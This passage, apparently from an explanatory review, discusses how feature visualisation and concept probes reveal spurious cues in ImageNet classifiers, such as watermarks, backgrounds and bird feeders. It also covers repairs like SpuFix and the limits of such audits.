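The distance between two units is 0 if their images excite the layer in the same proportions and about 0.71 if they excite completely different units. A standard outlier-detection program then flags the units that are most isolated from their neighbours. The method needs no photographs up to this point.

The program flagged the most unusual 1% of units in a 512-unit layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The optimised images for one of them, unit 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit responded to such characters, Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet photographs and pasted seven random Chinese characters into a copy of each. Unit 154 separated the originals from the copies with an AUC of 0.94. Several neighbouring units that the program had not flagged also responded to the characters. The researchers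 found similar units in MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, including one in DenseNet121 that responds to Latin letters.

The test shows that these units encode text, but the evidence that the classifier relies on text for some class is indirect. When the researchers gave the optimised images to ResNet-18, it often labelled them "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Images optimised for the logits of some of these classes also contained character-like shapes, and other researchers had already reported a link between cartons and Chinese watermarks. The researchers could have tested this directly with the 998 pairs of photographs by counting how many predictions changed to "carton" when the characters appeared, which would have measured sufficiency for that class.

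Bykov and colleagues took a DenseNet121 trained on ImageNet and continued its training on a smaller collection of chest X-rays, as engineers often do to adapt a network. They then retested the unit for Latin letters, and its AUC on photographs with inserted text had fallen from 0.84 to 0.81. An X-ray classifier built this way may therefore contain a unit that can detect printed tags, even if none of its training X-rays has one. The experiment does not show that the X-ray predictions depended on this unit.

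The audit's clearest example of a concept missing from a dataset came from a CLIP network, which learned from an undisclosed collection of images and captions. The optimised image for one unit suggested *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no pictures of *Star Wars*, so the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most strongly gave a misleading impression of what it responds to. A separate search for text that activates the unit also pointed to *Star Wars*. This is a success for the search but not a case of spurious reliance, since there is nothing wrong with a network having such a unit.

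### Roads for cars and grass for horses

A method for finding spurious correlations can itself rely on them. TCAV, for example, needs a direction in the network's activations that represents a concept such as "horse". Researchers usually get one by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish activations for photographs with a horse from those for photographs without one. *Probing the Probes* examines such probes for 148 concepts in a ResNet-50 by optimising images to produce activations that point in a probe's direction. The results therefore describe the probes, not the network's class logits.

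The images for "horse" contained grass or hay as well as parts of horses. Those for "car" contained roads and vegetation, and those for "boat" contained water. The researchers then tested the probes on photographs that kept the object but had a random picture as the background. Average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of this drop may come from the editing, since a horse pasted into a kitchen looks odd. A second type of probe, trained with masks that show which pixels belong to the object, helps to judge how much. Its optimised images contained less background, and its accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. It kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, whereas the ordinary probe kept less than a sixth, so the ordinary probe clearly depended more on the background.

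In another experiment, the researchers collected unedited photographs that a probe had wrongly classified as containing a concept, and trained a second probe to recognise these mistakes. The second probe never saw an example of the concept, yet it detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original. A probe can thus get most of its accuracy from the things that usually appear with an object. If someone used such a probe to test whether a classifier relies on horses, a positive result might mean that the classifier relies on grass.

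### Absent concepts and unlabelled ones

The table below compares some of the findings. The last column shows what an auditor could have learned from ImageNet or, for the probe, from the labelled collection used to test it.

| Concept and response | Found by | Test on photographs | In the labelled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder, "hummingbird" | Neuhaus and colleagues | Feeders without hummingbirds get the label | Yes, but hummingbird feeders only with hummingbirds |
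| Water jet, "fireboat" | Neuhaus and colleagues | Fountains get the label | Yes, in photographs of fountains |
| US flag, "flagpole" | Pennisi and colleagues; Neuhaus and colleagues | Flags without flagpoles get the label | Yes, unlabelled |
| Flowers, "bee" | Pennisi and colleagues | None for the class | Yes, unlabelled |
| Chinese characters, a unit linked to "carton" | Bykov and colleagues | The unit responds to inserted characters | Yes, as watermarks |
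| Roads, a probe for "car" | *Probing the Probes* | Accuracy falls with new backgrounds | Yes, with object masks |
| *Star Wars*, a unit in CLIP | Bykov and colleagues | None with a known answer | No |

Only the last concept was entirely missing from the labelled data. Most of the others appeared in it, but nobody had marked where. Bykov and colleagues had to leave a photograph of a carton out of their test because it already had a watermark.

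The feeder is an intermediate case. If validation photographs resemble the training ones, seven or eight of the 50 hummingbirds should have a visible feeder, so an auditor could test whether the feeder is necessary by checking whether the classifier also recognises hummingbirds without one. Testing whether it is sufficient requires a feeder without a hummingbird, and in the training set hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs of that class. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that test performance can't reveal this kind of error, which they call a spurious class extension. This is slightly too strong, since a test photograph of a bee on a feeder would count as a mistake if the classifier labelled it a hummingbird. But such photographs are so rare that an auditor would learn little from one misclassified bee among 50.

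A classifier's reliance on water jets can show up in ordinary test results. Fireboats and fountains are both ImageNet classes, and jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains. If a classifier labels fountains "fireboat", its accuracy on "fountain" falls, and a table of which classes it confuses would show the error. An optimised image of a jet then helps to explain why this happens.

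The concepts found are fairly uniform. Most are the object's usual surroundings, such as snow, water, grass, leaves or flowers, or things people photograph with it, such as a feeder, a flag, the face in the gown study or the arm on the dumbbell. A smaller group, text and watermarks, comes from how people publish pictures and is unrelated to the scene. The repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem, since nearly all these networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs. It also reflects what people can name, since a slight colour cast or a certain kind of blur could matter just as much but go unrecognised.

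### Repairs

Of these four audits, only the one by Neuhaus and colleagues led to a repaired classifier. Because they had already divided the logit into contributions, they could remove the spurious ones:

$$f_c^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S_c} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of spurious components for class $c$. Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder has a "hummingbird" logit of 12, of which the feeder component contributes 5, and the next-highest logit is 9. The repair lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 7, so the classifier no longer predicts "hummingbird". The repair requires no new labels or training. To apply it to another network, the researchers look for the direction along which that network's activations vary most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training photographs of the class.

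On the robust ResNet-50, the repair raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, which closes 36% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers report a check in which this improvement did not depend on how they had collected the images. Without that check, the result could be circular, because they had used $\alpha_l$ to find the test photographs and the repair removes $\alpha_l$. The repair helped other networks less, closing 21% of the gap for VOLO-D5, 8% for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, and about 2% for the CLIP network in the table.

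More varied training data improved ConvNeXt-L more than the repair did. Pretraining it on ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, raised its AUC from 0.803 to 0.910. A network trained to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds can't treat one as a sign of the other. However, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

The repair also lowered the robust network's test accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the drop as partly a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the cropped test image often doesn't show the object, and the network had been getting the right answer from the ice rink or the gym. Test accuracy alone would therefore make the repair look harmful.

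The repair in *Probing the Probes* is less complete. If $v$ is the direction of the original probe and $u$ the direction of the one trained on its mistakes, both of length 1, the researchers subtract the part they share:

$$v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

After the subtraction, the optimised image for "car" contained much less road and vegetation. But the average cosine between $u$ and $v$ was 0.62, so the subtraction removed a large part of the probe, and some of what it removed may have represented the car itself.

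### Searches that found nothing

Published examples come mostly from searches that worked. A paper has room for only a few pictures, so its authors choose ones where the flag or the feeder is easy to see. None of these audits reports how many suspicions failed a test on photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious features in 233 classes but built their collection for 100 of them, so readers can't tell whether the other 133 would have passed the same test.

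Some of the audits contain enough information for a partial count. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected ten components in each of 1,000 classes, so the 322 features are about 3% of the total, and 767 classes had none. The 767 can't serve as an estimate of how many classes are free of the problem, because the second person checked only the components the first had marked and so couldn't catch features the first had overlooked.

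Comparing two audits gives some idea of how much a single audit can miss. Singla and Feizi used looser criteria than Neuhaus and colleagues and reported more features, 630 in 357 classes. But they reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' Spurious ImageNet dataset, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "dumbbell". The two audits used different networks, so Singla and Feizi's network may not have relied on a few of the features in those classes. However, Neuhaus and colleagues checked the features for "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car" on that network and found that it relied on them too.

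Unusually, Bykov and colleagues give the results for the units that their program flagged. In ResNet-18 it flagged five or six units (they say five but list six), and one had a recognisable connection with text. So did four of 13 in MobileNetV2 and one of ten in DenseNet121. In CLIP, one of six responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. Across the four models, about one in five flagged units looked suspicious. The researchers found the unit for Latin letters in DenseNet121 only when they widened the search from ten units to 35. They also point out that if many units in a layer respond to watermarks, none of them will look unusual, so the method will miss the most widespread problem.

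Even a successful search can miss a cue the classifier relies on. In *Probing the Probes*, heatmaps showed that the probe for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps to check for sky. The optimised images did not make this apparent because the cue is tied to a position rather than an object. Pennisi and colleagues mention that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random starting point, and produces unclear images. An auditor can't tell from an unclear image for "bee" whether the classifier relies on flowers, and readers can't tell how often this happens if a paper shows only the clear images.
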